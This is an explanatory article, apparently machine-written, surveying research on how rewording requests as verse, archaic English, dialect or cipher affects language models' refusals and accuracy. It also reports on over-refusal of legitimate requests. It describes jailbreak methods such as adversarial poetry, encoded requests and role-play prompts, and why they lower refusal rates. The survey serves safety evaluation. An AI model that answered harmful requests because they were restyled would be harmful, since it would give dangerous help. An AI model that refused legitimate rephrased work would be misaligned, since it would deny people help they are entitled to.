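# How verse, archaic language, dialect and cipher affect refusal and accuracy in language models

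## Refusal training and what counts as a change of style

Large language models write text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Companies that offer them as assistants also train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help building a weapon or running a fraud. A model that refuses a harmful request in ordinary modern prose will sometimes answer it when it is written as a poem, in the English of an earlier century, in a dialect or in a cipher.

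This kind of rewording, meant to leave the request itself unchanged, is a style shift. It is a security problem because rewording a request takes very little effort. Someone with no bad intentions who writes in a dialect or likes to ask questions in rhyme may also get a refusal or a wrong answer that the same question in standard prose would not have produced.

### How a model learns to refuse

Pretraining, the first stage of training, adjusts a model's internal numbers until the model is good at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting base model can continue a text in almost any manner found in its data, but it does not reliably answer questions and has not yet been trained to refuse.

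Developers then tune the base model to follow instructions, using example requests paired with good replies. Safety training adds examples that pair harmful requests with refusals. It often also includes harmless requests that look alarming, paired with helpful replies, so that the model does not learn to refuse every request that mentions a knife. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) describes the leading models of that year as trained for language modelling, instruction following and safety. Anthropic (2026) gives the same broad order for its current Claude models but does not give proportions.

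The Allen Institute for AI published the data for every stage of training its Olmo 3 models, so the share devoted to safety can be estimated. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. For the smaller reasoning model, the team then assembled 2,268,468 example requests, including 89,642 (about 4%) from three safety collections. Assuming a thousand tokens per example, the safety material would total about 90 million tokens, or roughly one for every 65,000 tokens of pretraining.

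Calling refusal training the last stage oversimplifies somewhat. The Olmo team mixed its safety examples with mathematics, code and chat, then used preference tuning (training on pairs of better and worse answers) and reinforcement learning (rewarding answers that pass a check). The larger reasoning model scored 64.8 on the team's safety tests after the initial tuning and 68.8 after reinforcement learning. A later version, which had longer reinforcement learning, scored 83.6.

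Safety data is less varied than pretraining text because of how people obtain each. Developers gather existing text in bulk for pretraining, but safety examples have to be made or selected. Someone must decide that a request is harmful and write, generate or check the proper reply. One of Olmo's safety collections draws on a set of 86,759 items that *WildGuard* (2024) documents. The set combines machine-written prompts, real conversations and older annotated data. It includes direct and devious requests, both harmful and harmless, so its variety is mainly in intent and tactics. A web crawl picks up ballads, sermons and dialect comedy without anyone planning for it, whereas a safety set will usually contain a ballad only if someone put one there. This can lead to what Wei and colleagues call mismatched generalization, in which the model's abilities extend to kinds of input that its safety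 training does not reach.

### Four ways to ask for bread

Take a harmless request: "Please give me a recipe for a plain loaf of bread." In verse it might become:

> My oven's hot, my flour is fine,
> My yeast is foaming in its cup;
> What must I do, and in what time,
> To see a golden loaf rise up?

An archaic version would be "I pray thee, good mistress, teach me how one may bake a plain loaf." This changes the register, which is a variety of language tied to a setting or period, such as legal, literary or archaic language. A dialect belongs to a region or community and has its own words and grammar. A Glaswegian might ask, "Gonnae gie us a recipe fur a plain loaf?" A cipher replaces the characters of a message by a fixed rule, as in a newspaper puzzle: "Qmfbtf hjwf nf b sfdjqf gps b qmbjo mpbg pg csfbe."

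| Change | Vocabulary | Syntax | Spelling | Length | Implied genre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verse | "Recipe" and "bread" disappear; images come in | Bends to fit metre and line | Unchanged | 29 words against 11 | Poem |
| Archaic register | Obsolete words and courtesies | Older verb forms and word order | Modern here, often not | 14 words | Play, sermon or old letter |
| Dialect | Regional words | Regional grammar | Often follows pronunciation | 9 words | Everyday talk |
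| Cipher | Unchanged once decoded | Unchanged once decoded | Every word changes | Same number of letters, usually more tokens | Puzzle or secret message |

A cipher thus completely changes how a sentence looks but keeps its wording, whereas verse rewrites the sentence in ordinary English words.

The four also differ in whether writers use them intentionally. *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (Troiano, Velutharambath and Klinger, 2021) divides styles into those that writers choose, including registers and genres, and those that they show unintentionally because of who they are. Writers nearly always choose to use verse or archaic English, but they often use dialect without meaning to, so a study of dialect also measures how a system treats people who are not trying to trick it. Ciphers don't fit either category, because the survey requires a restyled text to read like something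 a person would naturally write.

### Why "same meaning, different style" is an idealization

Experiments on style shifts need to change the wording of a request without changing what is requested, but rewording usually changes the request at least slightly. The baker in the poem has a hot oven and live yeast, so a recipe for soda bread no longer fits, and a reader could reasonably reply with a baking time instead of a recipe. A reader of the archaic version might give instructions from before ovens had thermostats. Even the Scots sentence changes the request, because in Scotland a plain loaf is a particular kind of bread with a dark, hard crust.

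Researchers who build systems for rewriting text in a new style met this difficulty well before it came up in work on refusal. *Contextualizing Variation in Text Style Transfer Datasets* (2021) uses the term "style entanglement" for cases where the same words carry both style and content. For example, rewriting an expert's sentence for a layman can keep the gist but lose details. *Learning to Generate Text in Arbitrary Writing Styles* (2023) reports a measured trade-off, in which settings that brought the output closer to the target style preserved less of the content. Troiano and colleagues found the same pattern across their field, where systems that kept the meaning usually changed the style very little.

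Metaphor is the hardest case. It replaces the explicit word with an indirect reference, which removes a cue that a model may have learned to refuse and also allows a second reading of the request. If a model then answers, it may have failed to recognize the harm, or the rewritten request may be milder. If the answer is useless, the model may have misread the metaphor. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) turned 1,200 harmful prompts into verse for *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, and they concede that some drift is "inherent to versification". They discarded the poems that left their original category of harm, which were fewer than 1% of the total. This check is loose because a request can change without leaving its category, as the bread poem did while still being about baking.

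A stricter method is to compare each rewritten request with its original. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, tested 370 harmful requests in five wordings, including a paraphrase, a Chinese translation and an indirect question, and checked the rewordings against the originals. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 27.8% of the requests drew an unsafe answer in at least one wording. The figure was 25.9% when the researchers kept only rewordings that preserved the intent, so changes in intent explain little of the result. However, these rewordings altered the style much less than verse does, and a language model compared them with the originals.

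### Measuring refusals and unsafe answers

A safety test starts from a list of harmful requests. Three lists recur throughout this research:

- AILuminate, which Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, built for the industry consortium MLCommons, has 24,000 prompts in 12 categories of hazard, half of them secret; a public sample of 1,200 ships with testing tools such as PyRIT.
- HarmBench, from Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, has 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 involving images.
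- AdvBench, from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), has 520 harmful instructions, which an uncensored model generated from a few handwritten examples.

AdvBench is the weakest of these as a sample of what people ask. Golchin and Wetter (2026) compared its items pairwise in *Intent Laundering* and found that more than 45% were near-duplicates of another item. Practitioners quoted in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) had the same complaint. HarmBench is less repetitive, but Golchin and Wetter found both sets full of overt words such as "steal", which real wrongdoers tend to avoid. In a study of style, if the plain version of a request contains many such words and the poem has none, those words, rather than the lack of metre, may explain part of the plain version's high refusal rate.

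The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that draw an answer judged unsafe:

ASR = (number of unsafe answers ÷ number of harmful requests) × 100%

Suppose a tester sends 200 harmful requests in plain prose. The model declines 180, answers 12 unsafely and gives 8 vague or off-topic replies. The ASR is 12 ÷ 200, or 6%, and the refusal rate, the share of requests the model declines, is 90%. The tester then sends the same 200 requests in verse. The model declines 130, answers 48 unsafely and gives 22 vague or off-topic replies, so the ASR rises to 24% and the refusal rate falls to 65%.

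One report could describe that change as a rise of 18 percentage points and another as a fourfold increase. Both would be right, but neither figure is enough alone. A model that starts near zero can show a large ratio after a small rise. Going from 1% to 4%, for example, is also a fourfold increase, but a rise of only 3 points. A rise from 60% to 78% is again 18 points, but the ratio is only 1.3. AILuminate bases its grades mostly on the ratio to a reference system. If a system gives 3% unsafe answers and the reference gives 2%, the ratio is 1.5 and the grade is "Fair". Only the top grade depends on an absolute figure, at most 0.1% unsafe answers.

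Refusal rate and ASR do not always move in opposite directions, because some replies are neither refusals nor unsafe. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, translating the requests into Chinese lowered both Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusal rate, from 71.4% to 58.6%, and its rate of unsafe answers, from 14.9% to 7.8%. Judged by refusals alone, the model would have seemed less safe after translation.

A model's measured refusal rate depends on what testers count as a refusal. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of requests about biological research, reports an overall refusal rate of 30.2% when only clear refusals count and 47.3% when partial and missing answers count too. A commercial product may also use a separate filter to block a request before it reaches the model, or to block the answer afterwards. A tester who does not log these blocks separately will attribute them to the model.

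Over-refusal is the opposite error, declining a harmless request. An ASR can mislead badly if over-refusal isn't also measured, because a model that refused every poem would score a perfect 0% on harmful poems. The older over-refusal tests have become easy. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) ran them on six commercial models and found them close to saturated. In Anthropic's own test, Claude Haiku 5.5 declined 0.33% of 300 legitimate questions about elections. Specialist subjects remain harder. Three models in RefusalBench declined more than half of the biology requests designed to be legitimate. A low over-refusal rate also doesn't show that a model handles harmful requests well. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely over-refused but handled single harmful requests somewhat worse than other recent Claude models.

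Rewording can also cause over-refusal. Zhou and colleagues reworded 250 harmless prompts. For between 6% and 18% of them, depending on the model, the model answered the original but refused at least one reworded version.

Early studies labeled answers as refusals by searching for stock phrases of apology, which fails when a model apologizes and then complies. Mazeika and colleagues found that under this method the attack success rate (ASR) could change by up to 30% depending on how long an answer the tester allowed. Most researchers now use a judge model, a language model that reads each answer and labels it safe or unsafe. Bisconti and colleagues took the majority vote of three judge models and had people label 600 of the answers as a check.

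Zhou and colleagues compared their judge with one human annotator on 185 answers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For unsafe answers, kappa was 0.86 overall, 0.92 in English and 0.81 where the request mixed Chinese into English. A second judge, from another company, gave the same label as the first on 95.2% of 250 answers. Kappa was only 0.67 for this comparison because both judges called more than 90% of the answers safe, so they would have agreed about 85% of the time by chance.

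Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, therefore treat an ASR as an estimate, based on an imperfect judge, of the share of answers that are unsafe under a correct reading of the rules. They add that two rates are comparable only if they measure the same thing. A method with a 5% chance of success per attempt reaches about 64% if the tester makes 20 independent attempts and counts any success, so a rate from one attempt is not comparable with a rate from the best of 20.

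Style makes the judge's task harder, because a model that receives a poem may well answer with one. Under the AILuminate rules, a character in a story may urge a bank robbery but the assistant may not do so in its own voice, so a change of genre can correctly change the label. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) also reports that judges become less reliable when the attack or the tested model differs from those used to validate them. If 20 of 200 prose answers and 20 of 200 verse answers are unsafe, a judge that catches 18 of the unsafe prose answers and 12 of the unsafe verse answers will report an ASR of 9% for prose and 6% for verse. The poems will look safer even though the model gave unsafe answers equally often in both styles.

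## Why understanding can reach further than refusal

A test can show that a model refuses fewer requests in verse than in prose without showing why. Much later work builds on an explanation that Wei and colleagues gave in 2023. They tested GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, then the leading models of OpenAI and Anthropic, and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo, and proposed two ways safety training can fail. One is mismatched generalization, where the model can understand a kind of request that its safety training doesn't cover. The other is competing objectives, where the request also invokes another aim that training rewarded, and that aim outweighs safety.

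### The evidence for competing objectives

A model is trained for language modelling, instruction following and safety, and one reply can usually meet all three aims. The aims conflict when a harmful request comes with an innocent-looking demand about the form of the answer that an ordinary refusal would break. Training discourages the model from refusing innocent demands, so it begins to comply. Each new token depends on the text so far, so a refusal is unlikely after a compliant opening, and pretraining favours finishing the answer.

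Wei and colleagues tested this by changing only the demand in the prompt. When the demand conflicted with refusing, GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 25% of 32 harmful requests and Claude v1.3 to 16%. When a demand of the same kind allowed a refusal, neither model gave any unsafe answers. The two prompts were about equally long and strange, so their strangeness cannot explain the difference.

### The evidence for mismatched generalization

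The main example is Base64, a standard encoding that represents data as ordinary characters. A large model can learn to read Base64 during pretraining, but people who write safety examples have little reason to use it. Wei and colleagues sent the 32 requests in Base64 and labelled each reply by hand as a refusal, an unsafe answer, or unclear if it was neither.

GPT-3.5 Turbo gave unclear replies to all 32 encoded harmful requests and also failed an encoded harmless question. GPT-4 answered the harmless question correctly and answered 5 of the harmful requests unsafely (16%), compared with 1 when the requests were in plain text. When the answers were also in code, GPT-4 answered 11 requests unsafely (34%) and Claude v1.3 answered 12 unsafely (38%).

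These figures support the explanation less firmly than its influence suggests. Encoding only the request is the cleanest test, and GPT-4 still refused 26 of the 32 requests, so most of its refusal training carried over. Claude v1.3 gave at most one unsafe answer in this condition. The large effect appeared only when the answer also had to be in code, which is an unusual demand about form, much like those used to show competing objectives. Wei and colleagues took this effect as a sign that the words a model has already written affect whether it goes on to refuse. Their best-known example therefore probably combines the two failures.

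Role-play prompts that were popular online at the time give better evidence that refusal follows the training data. There were signs that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 against harmful role play. It gave no unsafe answers under three of the four prompts and answered 9% of requests unsafely under the fourth, whereas GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to between 50% and 75% of requests under three of the four. Claude v1.3 also failed the harmless unicorn question under two of these prompts, which suggests that it had learned to refuse the role-play format itself as well as harmful requests. Other approaches still worked on it, and it gave unsafe answers to 84% of requests under one combination of techniques.

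Neither company had published its safety data, so Wei and colleagues had to assume what was missing from it, and they describe their evidence as "indirect confirmation". They also did not test requests written in verse. In their test labelled "poems", the poems are extra tasks set beside a harmful request in prose.

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, did the safety training themselves, so the training data was not secret. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a mix of harmless instructions and up to 5,000 plainly worded harmful ones, teaching it to refuse the harmful ones. The model then reliably refused new harmful requests in plain wording but did poorly on four unfamiliar kinds of prompt. But when the researchers sampled up to 128 answers to each prompt and kept the safest, the attack success rate fell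 by 60% on average. They concluded that the model had the knowledge to refuse but did not use it consistently.

This is a lenient test, because a model that refuses only 2% of the time has about a 92% chance of refusing at least once in 128 independent attempts. But it does show that refusal had not disappeared in the unfamiliar cases. So mismatched generalization is better thought of as a drop in the probability of refusing than as a point where safety training stops working.

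*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) reports a more recent case, in which combinations of techniques overcame refusal in an open OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters, though the same techniques mostly failed when used one at a time.

### Whether larger models close the gap

Wei and colleagues argued that scale alone would fix neither competing objectives nor mismatched generalization. Competing objectives come from what training optimizes. Wei and colleagues cited InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, whose tuning rewarded answers that people preferred but also penalized moving away from the base model and getting worse at predicting pretraining text. Training a model of any size involves trading these off against each other. Scale may even worsen mismatched generalization. GPT-3.5 Turbo was safe from encoded requests only because it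 could not read them. A larger model can read more kinds of text, and safety training may not cover all of them.

Their results also include prompts that drew fewer unsafe responses from GPT-4 than from GPT-3.5 Turbo. Under one popular role-play prompt, the unsafe share fell from 97% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 50% for GPT-4, and under another it fell from 66% to zero. GPT-4 also had more thorough safety training, so comparing these two models cannot isolate the effect of size.

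Later evidence gives the claim moderate support. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk on testing at the UK AI Security Institute, compared models' scores on a hard science exam with their resistance to attack in a public competition. More capable models resisted attack slightly better, but capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Targeted work on safeguards made a much larger difference. Davies's team needed about 10 minutes to break one model's safeguards and more than seven hours to break those of another model released six months later. Within a single model, the team needed about five hours to get past the safeguards for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects.

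The model's general ability is the same in both cases, so the difference between subjects suggests that the developer put more effort into protecting one than the other. But the attackers could use any technique, and separate filters provided some of the protection, so these times don't measure resistance to style shifts in particular. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, also from December 2025, says that testers found vulnerabilities in every system they examined.

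*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) concludes from seven models that size does not reliably predict robustness. Larger models tended to have lower attack success rates (a rank correlation of −0.64), but with so few models this could easily be chance (p = 0.12), so the result does not settle whether size predicts robustness.

Wei and colleagues argued that if size is not enough, safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter cannot flag a request written in an encoding it cannot decode. They also suggested bringing human values into training from the start. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) tried this in part by adding a safety stage before the usual tuning, and attack success rates were lower in models of up to 8 billion parameters.

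### A model with two rates

The argument so far involves two quantities that a single attack success rate combines. Let c be the comprehension rate, the probability that a model understands a reworded request well enough to carry it out. Let r be the probability that it refuses a request it has understood. The chance of a competent harmful answer is then

c × (1 − r)

The figures below are invented to show how this works.

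| Wording | Comprehension rate (c) | Refusal rate given comprehension (r) | Chance of a competent harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prose | 0.98 | 0.97 | 2.9% |
| Moderate style shift | 0.95 | 0.60 | 38% |
| Very hard encoding | 0.15 | 0.10 | 13.5% |

Comprehension barely falls from plain prose to the moderate shift, but the share of understood requests that the model answers rises from 3% to 40%. In the hard encoding, that share rises to 90%, but comprehension drops to less than a sixth of its level at the moderate shift. Risk can therefore peak where text is unusual but still readable. Risk can never exceed c, the share of requests the model understands, so even a model that refused nothing would give competent harmful answers to at most 15% of requests in the hard encoding.

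Risk could be highest for plain prose instead of peaking at moderately strange wording. This would happen if every stranger wording reduced comprehension by a larger factor than it increased the share of understood requests that the model answers. For example, if comprehension halved while that share rose only from 3% to 5%, the risk would fall from 2.9% to about 2.5%. Only measurement can settle which change is larger for a particular model and style.

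Better comprehension can also change which wording is riskiest. Suppose a stronger model raises c for the hard encoding from 0.15 to 0.90 while r stays at 0.10. The encoding's risk rises from 13.5% to 81%, now the highest of the three wordings. To keep it at 13.5%, the developer would have to raise r from 0.10 to 0.85.

The 2023 data show why it helps to measure comprehension and refusal separately. GPT-4 gave 5 unsafe answers out of 32 (16%) both for the common encoding and for a letter-substitution cipher. If unclear replies count as failures of comprehension, GPT-4 understood 31 of the encoded requests and refused 26 of those (84%), but understood only 12 of the requests in cipher and refused 7 of those (58%). If it had understood the cipher as well as the encoding and still refused 58% of the requests it understood, about 40% of its answers would have been unsafe. These are rough estimates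 from small numbers. Wei and colleagues raised the same concern when they suggested that a successor to GPT-4 might follow the cipher reliably.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, had already combined both rates in a score that is zero for a refusal and otherwise the average of two ratings, for how specific and how convincing the answer is. They also sent reworded harmful requests to a model without safety training, where any drop in quality had to come from the rewording. The rewordings that most reduced refusal in ordinary models tended to produce the poorest answers, and a drop in quality also appears in harmless tasks. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) likewise reports poor answers to requests in ciphers and little-used languages, and warns that the threat may grow as models get better at reading them.

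Neither rate is easy to observe. A model may refuse a message because it looks suspicious, without having understood it. If q is the chance of this, the refusal rate that a tester records is

c × r + (1 − c) × q

Suppose a model understands 15% of prompts and refuses 10% of those, as with the hard encoding (c = 0.15, r = 0.10), and 80% of its responses to the remaining prompts are recorded as refusals (q = 0.80). The recorded refusal rate is then about 70%. The model would look cautious even though it refused few of the prompts it understood, and a stronger version that could read the encoding might be much less safe.

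The same difficulty affects a result on verse. Bisconti and colleagues found that, in some model families, smaller models gave fewer unsafe answers to poems than larger models did. They suggest that the small models may fail to work out the metaphors, which would mean a low c, or may fall back on refusal when an input is unusual, which would mean a high q. Their "safe" label covers both refusals and harmless replies that miss the point, so the attack success rate cannot separate the two explanations.

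One remedy is to estimate c with many harmless requests in the same style, because a single request can mislead. GPT-4 answered the unicorn question correctly in the letter cipher, yet 20 of its 32 replies to harmful requests were unclear. Claude v1.3 failed the question when both request and answer were in code, but gave 12 unsafe answers that were on topic.

We can also split r into the chance that the model recognizes an understood request as harmful and the chance that it then refuses. A model that refuses 60% of the requests it understands might recognize 62% of them as harmful and refuse nearly all of those, or recognize nearly all of them and refuse 62% of those. *HARC* (2026) found partly separate internal signals for harmfulness and refusal in open models, so either case could happen. More training examples of disguised harmful requests might help in the first case, but in the second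 the model needs training to refuse the requests it already recognizes as harmful.

### Rival explanations

If a model refuses a request less often when it is rewritten as a poem, that does not by itself support mismatched generalization. Safety training may not cover the poem's style, but the rewriting may also have removed alarming words, made the request seem literary, made it ambiguous and given the model another task. Bisconti and colleagues acknowledge that they did not isolate which part of poetic form was responsible. Each explanation leads to at least one prediction that none of the others does on its own.

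| Explanation | Why refusal falls | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatched generalization | Safety examples do not cover the style | Refusal falls even when the alarming words, the meaning and the purpose stay clear, and recovers when safety training includes that style |
| Trigger words | Rewriting removes words that the model has learned to refuse | Putting the words back into the poem restores refusal, and removing them from plain prose lowers it about as much as verse does |
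| Harmless frame | A literary setting suggests an innocent purpose | Stating that purpose in plain prose lowers refusal, while an equally unusual style with sinister associations does not |
| Ambiguity | The new wording has an innocent reading | Human readers also disagree about the request, and a plain sentence fixing its meaning restores refusal |
| Competing objectives | The frame adds an aim, such as completing a literary task | The model recognizes the harm but answers anyway, and a stronger demand for literary form lowers refusal further |

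There is strong evidence that trigger words prompt refusals. Golchin and Wetter found that models which had refused nearly all the requests in standard test sets answered most of them once they were rewritten without overtly alarming language. The cues that models learn to refuse can also be quite ordinary. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, removed the harmful part of harmful training requests, leaving, for example, a request about retrieving documents from an office filing cabinet legally. A version of Llama 3 without safeguards refused 3.6% of these harmless remnants before safety training and 71.4% afterwards, even though the training had included harmless examples.

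Rewording the remnants to be less like the training requests lowered the figure to 45.4%. The loosest rewordings also dropped some details, which may explain part of the fall. Still, the model had evidently learned to refuse ordinary phrasing along with the harm. This brings the trigger-word explanation close to mismatched generalization, and Wei and colleagues counted replacing sensitive words with synonyms as an example of the latter. The two explanations predict different results when an unfamiliar text keeps its alarming words, as archaic or dialect versions of a request can. A cipher fits both explanations because it hides every word.

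*DeflectBench* (Kanke, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that framing can affect refusal without any unusual style. Kanke asked four models to reply to 80 claims with fallacies such as personal attacks or changes of subject. When the request was direct, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 37.6% of the time and GPT-5.5 32.8%. When the same task was presented as debate coaching for students, the rates fell to 0.6% and zero. When the request instead mentioned a political campaign, they rose to 85.2% and 100%. The choice of claim mattered far less, with average refusal varying by only 11 percentage points across the 80.

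All these requests were in ordinary modern prose, and the direct, coaching and campaign versions all included the name of the requested fallacy, so neither an unfamiliar style nor a missing trigger word can explain the swing in refusals. However, the frames changed the model's role, the form of the answer and the stated purpose together, and none was literary. The other two models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3, refused almost nothing under any frame. In the coaching condition, each model also named the fallacy it had used in 89% to 99% of its answers, as a teacher might, so the frame changed what the models wrote as well as how often they refused.

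Ambiguity differs from the other explanations because it can make answering partly reasonable. Someone who sends a poem about a key that opens every door might want to know how to pick locks, or might only want another verse about keys. A model that supplies the verse has not failed a safety test. If it supplies working instructions, it has found the harmful reading and acted on it, and ambiguity is a much weaker excuse. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, changed intent had a small effect, which counts against ambiguity as a general explanation. But their rewordings were milder than poems, so ambiguity could still be the explanation for poems.

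Competing objectives are hardest to distinguish from a harmless frame, because in both cases the model may mention the literary setting and then answer. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark of the reasoning that some models write before they answer, has one label for reasoning that acknowledges a request as harmful and overrides the objection, and another for reasoning that recasts the request as fictional, educational or otherwise acceptable. Changing requests from prose to verse should make the first pattern more common if competing objectives explain the effect of verse, and the second if the frame makes the request seem harmless. Written reasoning is only a partial guide to what produced an answer, so a stronger test would also vary the literary demand while keeping the harmful request in plain prose.

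## What unusual styles cost in task accuracy

Researchers can estimate the comprehension rate in the two-rate model by using harmless problems with known answers. A language model has no reason to refuse these problems, so if the rewording preserved every number and condition, a wrong answer usually indicates that the model failed to understand the problem or reason correctly.

Accuracy is a stricter standard than comprehension, so drops in accuracy probably overstate how much comprehension falls. Misreading one word of an arithmetic problem can make a model's answer wrong, but a model can often give a useful answer to an open question after grasping only the gist.

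### Emotional and archaic wording

In *TEMPER*, Dokme, Reichman and Heck (2026) tested whether emotional wording makes models worse at problems whose content stays the same. They took 900 problems: 400 from GSM8K (school maths word problems), 300 from MultiArith (easier arithmetic) and 200 from ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science). They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to rewrite each problem in six emotional tones. The model then turned each emotional version back into neutral prose without access to the original. This gave 5,400 pairs of emotional and neutral versions.

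The team checked automatically that every number was preserved, used a second language model to look for changes in the mathematics, and reviewed the flagged cases by hand. About 1% of the emotional versions had changed the problem, and the team replaced them.

Eighteen models, from one with a billion parameters to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, then tried the problems. The figures below are percentages of correct answers when the prompt did not ask for step-by-step working.

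| Models | Problems | Original | Emotional | Neutralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve open models (average) | GSM8K | 78.6 | 73.5 | 77.4 |
| Twelve open models (average) | ARC-Challenge | 82.5 | 76.3 | 81.3 |
| Six frontier models (average) | GSM8K | 96.5 | 94.2 | 95.0 |
| Six frontier models (average) | ARC-Challenge | 96.3 | 94.2 | 95.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | GSM8K | 97.0 | 95.8 | 95.8 |

Dokme and colleagues summarize the loss of accuracy from emotional wording as 2 to 10 percentage points. A few results fall outside that range. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model lost 11 points on MultiArith, GPT-5.4 lost only 0.3 on ARC-Challenge, and two 7-billion-parameter models did slightly better on the emotional version of MultiArith. Disgust lowered accuracy the most, by 6.4 points on average, and joy the least, by 1.9.

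One problem asks how far a man is from home after he drives west for 5 hours and then east for 8 hours, both at 18 miles per hour. The answer is 54 miles. A small Qwen model got this right in the original, the neutral version and a padded paraphrase. When the text called the drive disgusting and the speed pathetic, the model answered 234, the total distance driven.

To check whether length or rewording alone caused such errors, the team had another model pad each problem with neutral filler until it was about as long as the emotional versions. Accuracy changed by about one point on average, sometimes up and sometimes down, so most of the loss came from the emotional content.

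Neutralizing the emotional wording restored 4,488 of the 6,388 answers (70%) that it had turned from right to wrong. This somewhat overstates the recovery, because almost any new wording would correct a few of those answers by chance. Average accuracy is a better measure. On GSM8K, neutralizing recovered 3.9 of the 5.1 points that the open models had lost, but only 0.8 of the 2.3 points that the frontier models had lost, and none for GPT-5.4. The neutral version is rewritten from the emotional one, so any small error in the first rewrite carries over into the second, which may explain much of the accuracy that the strongest models still lose.

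Telling the model to ignore emotional language worked less well. In a test on eight models, this instruction reduced the loss in accuracy for two and increased it for five.

An obvious guess is that emotional problems are harder because the text is unfamiliar. Researchers measure how unfamiliar a text is to a model by its perplexity. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens))

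where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

In a control experiment using perplexity, Dokme and colleagues rewrote all 900 problems in three further styles: an archaic one with Shakespearean vocabulary and verb forms, a bureaucratic one, and one that described decay and grime in a flat, unemotional tone. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, then solved the rewritten problems whose mathematics was unchanged.

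| Wording | Perplexity | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.6 | |
| Padded paraphrase | 16.5 | About zero |
| Emotional | 23.0 | About 3 points |
| Decay and grime, flat tone | 22.1 | About 3.5 points |
| Archaic | 23.0 | None |
| Bureaucratic | 8.1 | None (a change of 0.27 points) |

The archaic and emotional versions were equally unfamiliar to the model, but only the emotional ones reduced accuracy. The team concludes that emotional content competes for the model's attention, and that an unusual register does not reduce accuracy by itself. This matters for safety because a model may fully understand a harmful request written in archaic language. If that register also makes the model less likely to refuse, it may answer such requests as capably as if they were in modern English.

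The evidence on archaic language is still weak. It comes from two small models, and the paper reports the accuracy loss as "none", without a number or a margin of error. The 95% interval for the same Llama model's loss from emotional wording on GSM8K runs from 2.2 to 8.0 points, so a test of roughly this size could easily miss an archaic loss of a point or two. The test also used modern problems reworded in archaic language, whereas real texts from 1600 have irregular spelling and refer to things that a modern reader, or a model, may not recognize.

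### Dialect

Research on dialect found larger losses, though much of it used models that are now old. For *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) hired 13 speakers of African American English to rewrite 1,216 coding, maths, logic and planning problems from seven benchmarks. Annotators with a background in computer science handled the coding problems. Other speakers checked that the rewrites sounded natural, and non-speakers checked that they kept the essential information.

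Averaged over thirteen models, the share of problems solved fell from 59.7% to 52.9% when they were written in dialect. OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, fell only from 89.2% to 86.6%. GPT-4o fell from 83.2% to 71.6%, and about four fifths of that loss came from the planning problems, where its score fell from 78.3% to 31.2%. When GPT-4o was prompted to think step by step, its planning score in dialect rose to 66.2% and its overall loss shrank to about 4 points. It had evidently been able to read most of the problems but had failed to work them through.

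Perplexity explains part of the accuracy lost on dialect. Llama 3.1 70B's perplexity rose from 9.4 on the standard problems to 17.5 on the dialect versions. To test whether unfamiliarity explained the whole loss, Lin and colleagues added typing errors to the standard problems until their perplexity exceeded that of the dialect versions. The larger models still did worse on the dialect versions. Like the archaic result, this suggests that perplexity alone is a poor predictor of accuracy.

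Some errors came from specific phrases. In one coding problem, a sentence in dialect asked for a function with a given name. GPT-4o read the sentence as a general statement and did not use the name. Automated tests call a function by its name, so this kind of mistake can make an otherwise correct program fail. Asking models to rephrase the problem in standard English before solving it generally raised scores on both the dialect and standard English versions, but the dialect scores stayed below the standard English scores achieved without rephrasing.

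In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) covered more dialects with less realistic text. They used software that applies documented grammar rules to turn standard American English into six varieties: African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian, Singaporean and Southern English. They tested Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o-mini on questions from BoolQ (yes-or-no questions typed into Google), SciQ (school science) and MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects).

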